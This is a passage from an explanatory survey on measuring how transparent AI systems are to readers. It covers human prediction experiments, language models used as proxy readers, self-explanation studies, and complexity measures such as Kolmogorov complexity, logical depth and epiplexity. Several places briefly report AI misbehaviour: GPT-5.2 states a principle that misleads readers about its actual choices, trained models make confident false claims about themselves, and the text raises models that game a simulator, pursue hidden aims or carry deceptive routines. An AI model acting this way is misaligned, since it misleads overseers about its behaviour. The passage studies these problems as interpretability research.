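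This control changes D, and therefore the system's transparency under the formula. On ordinary photographs, the very short explanation "it names the animal correctly" predicts the system's answers with 5 percent error, so the system counts as highly transparent. On the balanced set, the same explanation predicts no better than guessing. The ordinary test measures how well people can anticipate the system in normal use, while the balanced test puts much more weight on anticipating its mistakes.

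Subtracting the baseline also gives a score for the explanation, not the system. A small gain may mean that the explanation is poor or that the system already does what people expect. In the second case, the system counts as transparent under the formula, because people need little or no explanation to predict it.

### Explanations that contain the answer

An explanation can also help people predict an output by revealing it. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features. The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's experiment included the approximation's output, which nearly always reveals the model's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine the extreme case of an explanation that encodes only the model's answer. People would predict perfectly with it but learn nothing about how the model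 works. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that asked people to predict outputs for the same inputs the explanations covered.

The transparency formula avoids this problem by measuring the length of a single explanation that covers all inputs. If every input comes with its own explanation containing the answer, the explanations together are at least as long as the full table of answers. They only seem short because the test presents them one at a time.

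Colin and colleagues show explanations during practice but not during the test. In counterfactual tests, the explanation can stay visible because it is about the original input and the question is about a changed version of it.

### Model size and visible workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the largest early experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of an apartment's features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Only some participants could see the weights. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

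In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those in the groups with a model then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. The guesses were most accurate among people who saw two weights and least accurate among people who saw eight, who did worse even than people who saw no weights. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same pattern.

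People who saw eight weights could have ignored them and done as well as those who saw none. The researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed these people. Allowing longer explanations never raises the lowest attainable error, but a particular long explanation can produce more errors than a short one. A poor result with a long explanation therefore doesn't show that the system needs an even longer one.

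Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights kept their own estimates closer to this price than people who didn't. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the apartment's odd layout. Similarly, hospital staff using the pneumonia model in Lipton's example would need to foresee its prediction for asthma patients and also notice that the prediction was dangerous.

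The number of features may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

An explanation can be longer because it has more rules, longer rules or more new concepts. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of these three using lists of if-then rules about aliens' food preferences and medical treatment. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions.

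Each additional line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each additional concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same terms in more rules had no reliable effect. Accuracy showed no clear trend with any of these changes, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Questions about changed inputs usually took longer than forward predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

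The researchers also compared rules that used a defined name for a concept, such as "windy or noisy", with rules that spelled the concept out each time. Using the name slowed people down by about 8 seconds in the food task and 13 in the medical one. Naming a long phrase once and reusing the name is a standard way to shorten a text. An explanation that uses fewer bits can therefore take longer to use, and a tight limit t can rule out the shortest description.

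Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested describing explanations in terms of "cognitive chunks", their basic units. A chunk might be a raw feature, a concept such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. Chunks may match human effort better than bits do, but they are harder to count. As Doshi-Velez and Kim note, an example can contain much more information than a single feature.

### Which explanations help

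Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten students took a second test, and 39 tests with 2,166 predictions remained after exclusions.

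LIME gave the weights of a few words or personal details. Anchor gave a condition under which the output would almost always stay the same. A third method listed small edits that would change the output, and a fourth showed a similar known example, called a prototype. A fifth combined the other four. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted new outputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

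Without explanations, students predicted the system's output correctly about 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by about 10 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18. No other method had a clear effect, though the intervals were wide enough to include moderate ones. Combining the methods didn't clearly help either. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but there was no evidence that these ratings predicted whether students would answer correctly.

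An explanation can be true and still not help people predict a system. The network judged one review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that it contained the word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the network's judgement of a version in which "teary" replaced that word. The explanation gave a condition that was enough for a positive judgement, but it didn't tell students what would happen without it. After students saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 responses to this item were correct.

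Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, in experiments with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, some participants studied five images with heatmaps and the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Other participants did the same without ever seeing heatmaps.

In the first task, the model told wolves from huskies mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied the most useful heatmaps predicted its answers with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for people who had studied none. In the second task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families, and several methods helped, but less than in the first. The third task used two kinds of fox that the model often confused, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers.

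Colin and colleagues also measured each heatmap's complexity by its compressed file size, a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. In the wolf task, simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful. For the leaves there was no conclusive relation, and complexity didn't explain why heatmaps failed for the foxes. They suspect heatmaps failed there because a heatmap can show that the model relied on the ears, but not whether it responded to their shape, size or colour. If so, simplifying the heatmap would not help, because the reader would still lack that information.

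### Predicting without being able to state the rule

These early experiments compared explanation methods that differed in many ways at once. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only how correct the explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. One stretch of each curve contained an added peak for class A or valley for class B, hidden among random rises and falls of similar size.

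A heatmap marked the stretch, either exactly or shifted to one side. It could stay visible during the test without revealing the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley. People practiced on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
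|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so people whose heatmap missed 30 percent of the stretch were close to chance. The difference in accuracy between 100 and 85 percent overlap was inconclusive. Among people with exact heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. How well the explanation works therefore depends on the choice of H, even among adults with similar education.

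Of those 23 accurate predictors, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but found it hard to put into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have learned which shapes under the heatmap went with which class without grasping the general rule. Under the formula, all 23 count as successful readers if ε is 20 percent.

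Participants' own reports would have led to a different conclusion. When the overlap was 55 percent, 37 percent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those who saw exact heatmaps.

### Language models as readers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, and people remember what they learned from earlier explanations. Many researchers now use a proxy reader, a language model that stands in for the person. A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and follow written instructions. The basic procedure has three steps:

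1. One language model writes a text explanation of a component or behaviour of the target system.
2. A second model receives the explanation and predicts what the component or system will do on other inputs. It has no access to the target's internal workings.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with what actually happens, and the agreement is the explanation's score.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure on the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each neuron is a unit whose activation rises and falls as the model processes text. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations. Over a thousand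 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but most descriptions scored poorly.

A language model used as a proxy reader can start afresh with each explanation, which a person can't do. This makes it practical to try many explanations of different lengths on the same reader. The result is the explanation length that model needs, which may not indicate the length a person needs.

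### Models that explain themselves

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five proxy readers then predicted the model's answers to similar questions, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. The researchers took the second question from the same data rather than editing the first, which avoided the unnatural cases that edits can produce.

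They scored the explanations by

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, readers have gained 10 of the 30 points they could have gained, so the score is one third. All 18 models' explanations helped, with scores between 11 and 37 percent. In percentage points, the gains were between 4 and 11. Explanations by other models that had given the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

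But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, whereas a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

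How much explanations help prediction depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer text. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test suits tasks requiring skill better than tasks requiring knowledge, which is consistent with the dollar bill problem.

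*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, and found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models didn't help readers predict what the models would do. It used five proxy readers, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models further helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

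Developers can also use a prediction test as a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one set of instructions tells the model that a simulator will use the model's written reasoning to predict its answers to related questions. A model trained this way could learn to write explanations that suit the simulator better than they suit people, so a fair test would need readers who weren't used in training.

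### How closely proxy readers match people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people and proxy readers on the same kind of task. In the human experiment, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that differed from ones it had already answered. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants were right at first but changed their minds because of a plausible but irrelevant detail.

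On a broader set of explanations and questions, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker proxy reader and 15 for a stronger one. The human and proxy figures don't cover exactly the same items, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that results from proxy readers can greatly overstate how much an explanation helps people. On the questions that people also answered, a proxy's predictions matched theirs about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

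Proxy readers can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how classifiers would label texts, for example by topic, emotion or the writer's profession. They chose the test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. On several datasets, a proxy reader given only the task and the names of the labels still scored above 70 percent. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50 percent, so the proxy must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Perhaps the same texts mislead both models. People might not make those mistakes, and the proxy's score would then overstate how easily they could predict the classifier.

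Explanations made little difference to most proxies' predictions. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it, and both sets of explanations scored 71.2 percent. Explanations helped more with emotions that are hard to tell apart, where the proxies did worse without them. Poché and colleagues used proxies with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

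Replacing the labels with names such as "Class 0" stops a proxy from relying on what the labels mean, but the highest-scoring explanations then simply revealed the original labels, for example by linking Class 0 to "surgeon". Poché and colleagues treat this as leakage because it doesn't explain how the classifier decides. Under the transparency formula, however, "Class 0 means surgeon" is a legitimate part of a short explanation, because it applies to every input and a reader who knows what surgeons do can use it to predict many outputs. Systems that behave as the reader expects therefore count as more transparent, even if the explanation doesn't describe how they work.

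Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using several proxies and comparing every explanation with one that only reveals the labels. Another approach is to build a proxy that imitates how people use explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) models the strategies people follow when an explanation consists of rules or weights, and fits the model to each participant's answers. Such a proxy could predict as people do, including their mistakes, but only for the kinds of explanation whose use the researchers have modelled.

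## How the reader's knowledge and time change the measure

The explanation "Class 0 means surgeon" helps only a reader who already knows what surgeons do. For anyone else, the explanation must also describe what surgeons do, which makes it longer. The length of an explanation therefore depends on what the reader already knows, and whether it works depends on how much effort the reader can put into it.

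### The cost of teaching a term

Algorithmic information theory has a notation for prior knowledge. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. If y already contains most of x, K(x|y) is small even when K(x) is large. For explanations, y is the reader's background knowledge, B. A writer can first teach a concept c and then use it to explain the system M, so apart from a few bits to separate the two parts,

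L(M | B) ≤ L(c | B) + L(M | B, c)

For example, suppose a system receives a whole number and answers yes if it is prime. A reader who knows the term needs only "yes if prime", which has 12 characters and takes 96 bits. Another reader might first need the definition "a prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide", which adds 456 bits, for a total of 552. A shorter explanation for this reader avoids the term: "yes if above 1 and only 1 and itself divide it" takes 368 bits.

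Teaching the term shortens the total explanation once the reader has to predict a second system with a similar rule about primes. The definition and two short rules take 648 bits, compared with 736 for two rules without the term. For ten such systems, the totals are 1,416 bits with the term and 3,680 without it. Minimum description length treats repetition in the same way. Finzi and colleagues note that a pattern that recurs in the data can go into the model once instead of being repeated.

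An inspector who must predict all ten systems learns the term only once, but it is clearer to count everything a reader has to learn for each system, and to report separately how much of that the reader could reuse. Dividing the work of learning the term among the ten systems makes sense for this inspector, but it would make the prime-number system count as more transparent whenever someone built another system that used primes, even though neither the system nor its reader had changed.

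Testers also need to fix B before they see the system. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a simulator that generates market data in which a learner has to find patterns. If the learner receives the simulator's code, the amount left to discover can fall sharply. Similarly, a reader who has already memorised an explanation of a network needs no further explanation, so testing that reader doesn't measure how transparent the network is to anyone else.

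### A short recipe for a large network

The strongest counterexample to judging explanations by length alone is the short code that produces a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but they can't say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, recognises a cat in an image.

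Reproducing a particular network from the code also requires the training images and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The images can take up far more space than the weights, so this recipe is short only for a reader who already has them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, does not have this problem. Finzi and colleagues note that it uses no human games and that the rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the weights take up megabytes.

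Suppose a similar program has 100 lines of 80 characters and trains a network with a million parameters. The program takes 64,000 bits, while the weights take 32 million at 32 bits each. The program is 500 times shorter and, with the same seed, reproduces the network exactly, but nobody can predict the network's moves by reading the program. Finzi and colleagues use the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each item of data. With 20 million moves as data, that comes to 120 trillion operations, which would take a person about 38 million years at one every ten seconds. Even with the finished weights, predicting one move would take about two million operations, or more than seven months at the same rate.

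A description can be shorter still and even slower to use. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers drawing random weights until they fit the training data. The seed and the number of draws then describe the network. If one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fits, the number of draws takes only about 1,000 bits to write down, but no computer could make that many draws.

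A training recipe doesn't let an unaided person predict what a network will do, although Lillicrap and Kording argue that it helps people change the network or build new ones, which a list of weights does not. In the transparency formula, the reader H and the time t exclude recipes only if H has no computer. A reader with a fast enough computer could retrain the network and run it on each input to predict every output perfectly, so testers have to specify the reader's tools as well.

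### Limiting the time or adding it to the length

Mechanistic transparency allows a person one hour with pen and paper for each small piece of a network, which rules out the training program as an explanation. But studying a network with 10,000 pieces might then take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A fixed limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since an explanation that takes 59 minutes to use passes and one that takes 61 minutes fails.

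The mathematical counterpart is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as the best compression possible when decompression has to finish within a set time. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that needs no fixed limit because it adds the running time to the length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives it as

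Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p prints x within t steps }

where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the time adds one bit. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) points out. A program that contains x and prints it provides a score to beat. Only finitely many combinations of program and running time could beat that score, so a computer can try them all.

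For human readers, the logarithm gives time far too little weight. A year has about 8,766 hours, so extending the work from an hour to a year adds only 13 bits, less than two characters of text. The 120 trillion operations of training add 47 bits to the program's 64,000, so the program still scores far better than the list of weights. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random draws add only about 1,000 bits.

Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps program length and running time separate. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts why he rejected a simpler definition, the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. That program may be only a few bits shorter than a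 much faster one, so a trivial change could make the depth jump.

Bennett gives three examples in *Complexity in the Universe*. A long string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is roughly a copy of it and copying is fast. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the known short program for them is slow, but nobody has proved that no short program is fast. A network that learned by self-play may be deep in the same way.

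Logical depth measures how slow the recipe is to run, without anyone having to decide how many steps are worth one bit. But it describes how hard the weights are to produce, which doesn't determine how hard the network's behaviour is to predict. Bennett's relative depth comes closer to measuring the difficulty of prediction. An object y is deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes y from x is slow. A good explanation should make the network's outputs shallow relative to the explanation, the input and what the reader knows.

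### What a limited reader can use or learn

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the observer's abilities. They represent these by a set V of prediction methods that the observer can carry out. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the average number of bits of surprise when the best method in V predicts Y without access to X, and H(Y | X) is the same quantity with access to X. If V contains every possible method, the result is the ordinary mutual information that Claude Shannon defined.

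Their main example is a set of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so by Shannon's measure the messages contain a lot of information about the plans. An observer who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Decrypting the messages increases the usable information, although in Shannon's theory no processing can increase mutual information. Similarly, the training program and the seed together determine everything the network will do, but the program gives a person practically no usable information about the next output.

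Researchers can estimate usable information from samples if V, the set of allowed prediction methods, isn't too complex. This is hard to apply to transparency because nobody can list the methods available to a human reader. Usable information also doesn't account for the length of an explanation.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that includes both length and time. Among programs that run within a time T, they choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data. Epiplexity is the length of this program, and it measures the structure a limited observer can extract. The bits still needed to specify the data are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to that observer.

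This gives a better account of pseudorandom strings for an observer who lacks the key. Such strings are simple under both time-bounded complexity and Levin's measure, because a short, fast program that contains the key can print them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, when the key is random and unknown, the strings have almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy. But a reader who is given the key has a short explanation of the string. A reader may therefore be able to use an explanation that they could not have discovered.

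An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows the difference. They used a row of 64 cells, each in one of two states, and a rule that updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly on rule 54, which had the highest epiplexity of the three. But a person who knows rule 30 can work out the answer with 3,072 look-ups, which would take about 51 minutes at one per second.

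To estimate epiplexity in practice, Finzi and colleagues encode a network's training process, because they found that storing its weights directly can greatly overstate how much information they contain. The time T then has to be long enough to repeat the training, which is far beyond what a person could do. Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better model of human interpreters than measures that assume unlimited computation, but it would need a T based on human abilities.

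### Parity of a thousand digits

A useful test for these measures is a person who has to say whether a string of 1,000 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The rule, "odd number of ones", still takes 144 bits. At one digit per second, applying it takes about 17 minutes, and a single slip reverses the answer. If the person has an independent chance p of a slip at each digit, the chance of a wrong answer is

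(1 − (1 − 2p)¹⁰⁰⁰) / 2

If the person makes one slip per 10,000 digits on average, they are wrong 9 percent of the time. At one slip per 1,000 digits, this rises to 43 percent, little better than guessing.

| Measure | Result for the parity rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | passes with an hour, fails with ten seconds |
| Levin's measure | about 154 bits, of which 10 are for time |
| Relative depth | shallow, because a short program finds the answer in about 1,000 steps |
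| Usable information | 0.56 bits per answer with one slip per 10,000 digits, 0.01 with one per 1,000 |
| Epiplexity | a short program and no randomness if T is long enough to read every digit; otherwise the answers look random |

Levin's measure and relative depth treat the task as easy, which it is for a computer. Only usable information accounts for the person's mistakes, because V can describe a reader who makes them.

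The parity system still seems transparent in an important sense, because someone who has seen its answer for one string can immediately predict that changing any single digit will reverse it. They need the 17 minutes of counting only for a new string. Combining length and time into a single number would hide this difference, so it is better to report the explanation length for several time limits and kinds of question. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*, Kolmogorov had already suggested studying how the length of a program depends on the time allowed.

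### When more detail doesn't help

Xu and colleagues assume that an observer can always ignore extra information, a condition they call optional ignorance. Under this condition, extra information doesn't make predictions worse on average, though it can in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information for one example can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the input.

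People often can't tell which information to ignore, as with the eight weights in the apartment experiments. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Wolter Pieters on a confusion effect, in which too much information about a system reduces people's understanding and trust. Saxon and colleagues studied 55 short descriptions of language software, such as translation tools and news aggregators. Four doctoral students rated how well each description explained what the system did and how it worked. Ten people recruited online then read each description and rated their own understanding.

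Readers reported better understanding when the description explained the task well, but their reported understanding had no clear relation to how well it explained the way the system worked. This is only weak evidence that the extra detail confused them, because it shows no benefit but doesn't show harm. The descriptions were also summaries of academic papers, which their authors hadn't written for the public, and nobody tested whether readers could predict the systems.

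Saxon and colleagues also imagine a "replication room", where a person with every relevant reference book has to rebuild a system from its description. A blank page is the worst description, and a complete printout of the source code and training steps is among the best, so by this standard the printout is almost perfectly transparent. They recognise that the test doesn't account for the reader's skill, so they also measure how close the description's style is to ordinary English.

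People also differ in how much detail helps them. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reviews evidence that people store both the exact details of what they read and its gist, and prefer to decide using the simplest version that still distinguishes the options. People who are good with numbers or enjoy mental effort can make more use of detail. Experts rely on gist more than beginners do when working in their own field, because they know which details matter.

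In one of Broniatowski's examples, a system that sorts online behaviour into two classes is right only 26.7 percent of the time. A beginner may think it is worse than a system with 52.4 percent accuracy. An expert will see that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time, while the other system is hardly better than a coin toss. The beginner would need a longer explanation to draw the expert's conclusion from the same figures.

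Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability fits everyone, but that each intended audience may have its own, based on the audience's mix of skills and personality traits. In the transparency formula, H could then represent a group. For example, a tester might look for the shortest explanation that lets nine tenths of hospital nurses predict a system accurately enough. An average over the group could hide the fact that the explanation doesn't work for some nurses.

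### Concepts that no human has yet

Sometimes no reader has the concept that would make an explanation short. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. The rules don't mention gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell without the concept of a glider, but a limited observer can predict much more by learning to recognise such objects. Before anyone had noticed gliders, an explanation that used them would have had to describe them first, but now it can simply name them for a reader who knows the game.

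A neural network may also rely on patterns that nobody has named. Gambhir and colleagues note that researchers can often inspect the features in a network's layers without being able to relate them to anything physically meaningful. If people can learn such a concept from a definition or examples, the explanation must teach it at first but can be shorter once the concept is common knowledge. The same network then counts as more transparent, so a claim about its transparency should specify who the readers were and when they lived.

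People may be unable to learn some concepts in any reasonable time. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that humans will never understand networks trained on complex tasks, though superhuman AI systems might. Gauderis and colleagues discuss Ayonrinde and Jaburi's more optimistic conjecture that, with some qualifications, humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Failing to find a short explanation wouldn't refute the conjecture, because people may not have found the right way to teach the concept yet.

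## Why predicting outputs does not show how a system works

The transparency formula uses only a system's outputs, so two systems that always give the same answers have the same explanation length, even if they reach those answers differently. This measure suits a reader who only wants to know what a system will do on inputs from D. Someone who needs to know what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, or after an engineer changes it, also has to know how it works.

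Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the steps in the explanation also match the model's internal steps. Formally, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that

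sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x) at every layer i, for x drawn from D

where aᵢ(x) stands for the activations that M computes at layer i for the input x, and sᵢ(x) for the activations that E gives for that layer. A complete trace of the network's calculation meets this standard perfectly, so a useful explanation also has to be short.

### Same answers, different steps

Two different programs can implement the eight-digit odd-ones system. The switch program starts with a switch off, flips it at every 1, and outputs yes if the switch is on at the end. The counting program adds up the ones and looks up the total in a table with entries for 0 to 8, where the entries for 1, 3, 5 and 7 are yes. Both programs give the same output on all 256 inputs, so "yes if the number of ones is odd" is behaviourally faithful to both. But after the digits 1110, the switch program has stored "on" and the counting program has stored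 the number 3.

Suppose both programs receive sixteen-digit inputs, and the counting program answers no whenever the total isn't in its table. The switch program still follows the rule, but the counting program gives the wrong answer for every input with 9, 11, 13 or 15 ones, which is exactly a quarter of the 65,536 possible inputs. A reader who knows about the table can predict all of these mistakes, but the rule alone would lead them to expect none.

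The programs also respond differently to edits. If an engineer changes the table entry for four ones from no to yes, the counting program's answers change for 70 of the 256 eight-digit inputs. No equally small edit would do this to the switch program, because it doesn't store how many ones it has read.

A tester can adapt the formula by including changes to the system in the test:

Pr[ H(E, x, c, t) ≠ M(x, c) ] ≤ ε

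Here c is a change, such as the edit to the table, and M(x, c) is the system's output for x after that change. The explanation of the counting program now has to mention the table, so the two programs can have different explanation lengths. The tester must choose which changes to include, as well as D.

Nobody can test a large network on every input, let alone do so again after every change to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation of outputs alone must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump many inputs together. Either way, it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In their example, an AI recommends buying a stock. A user who knows only that its earlier recommendations made money can't tell whether this one is based on the company's prospects or on some aim of the AI's own.

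### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers could also draw each internal unit's activation as a picture to see how each network built up the skull.

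One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through open-ended search. The researchers trained the other in the conventional way to reproduce the finished picture. The two networks produced the same output, but their internal pictures differed greatly. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as fractured, because it handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator with this problem, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

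When the researchers varied the networks' weights, the evolved networks were far better at varying whole concepts in the picture. Someone who had seen only the skull could not have predicted this difference. However, each of these networks draws a single picture, and it is still a hypothesis that large models have the same kind of disorder.

### Mechanistic transparency

Under the 2018 proposal for mechanistic transparency, researchers would build tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal program that developers can read without running the system. The steps in the pseudocode can be large operations, such as "sort", "pick the largest" or "detect cats". Each operation has its own pseudocode made of smaller ones, and so on down to parts of the network that a person can work through by hand.

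To be faithful, the pseudocode must lead back to the original network, or one so similar that the differences don't matter, when someone replaces every operation with its own pseudocode until only parts of the network remain. The tools may alter the network slightly to make it easier to explain, as long as it performs about as well. Developers should then deploy the altered network, since they can explain that one exactly.

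Substitution alone doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A network with 256 layers that classifies images has this faithful description:

output = f₂(f₁(input))

where f₁ is whatever the first 128 layers do and f₂ is whatever the other 128 do. Substituting the layers back in gives exactly the original network, but the reader has learned nothing. The proposal therefore also requires operations that a person can understand. A good explanation might describe how the network detects edges, combines them to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and uses those to judge what the image shows. It should also make repetition visible. Some networks apply the same small calculation at every position in an image, and the pseudocode should define that calculation once.

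The line with f₁ and f₂ looks short only because it leaves both names undefined. To predict the output, a reader needs the definitions, which contain the entire network. Counting the length of every definition rules out this explanation, but a shorter one still might not follow the network's own steps.

Before they deploy a system, developers could use such pseudocode to look for dangerous routines, for example one that deceives people. A prediction test that accepts a small average error can miss a dangerous routine that rarely runs.

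### Sorting, decision trees and exam answers

In 2020, alignment researchers discussed which familiar procedures would count as mechanistically transparent. One was quicksort, a method for putting a list in order. It picks an item, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and does the same to each group until nothing is left to separate. A reader can predict its output knowing only that it sorts the list, which is true of every sorting method, but has to know the steps to predict how long it takes. If quicksort always picks the first item, it makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, and 499,500 if the items are already in order.

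A small decision tree also counted as mechanistically transparent, because a person can read all of it. A large tree may not be mechanistically transparent, even if it is interpretable in the common sense that people can see why it gave a particular answer. The boundary depends on the size of the tree, and nobody in the discussion said exactly where it lies.

A person who shows their work on an exam is another example of something interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent. The written steps justify one answer, but they don't describe what happened in the person's brain. The person may have found the answer another way and written the steps afterwards.

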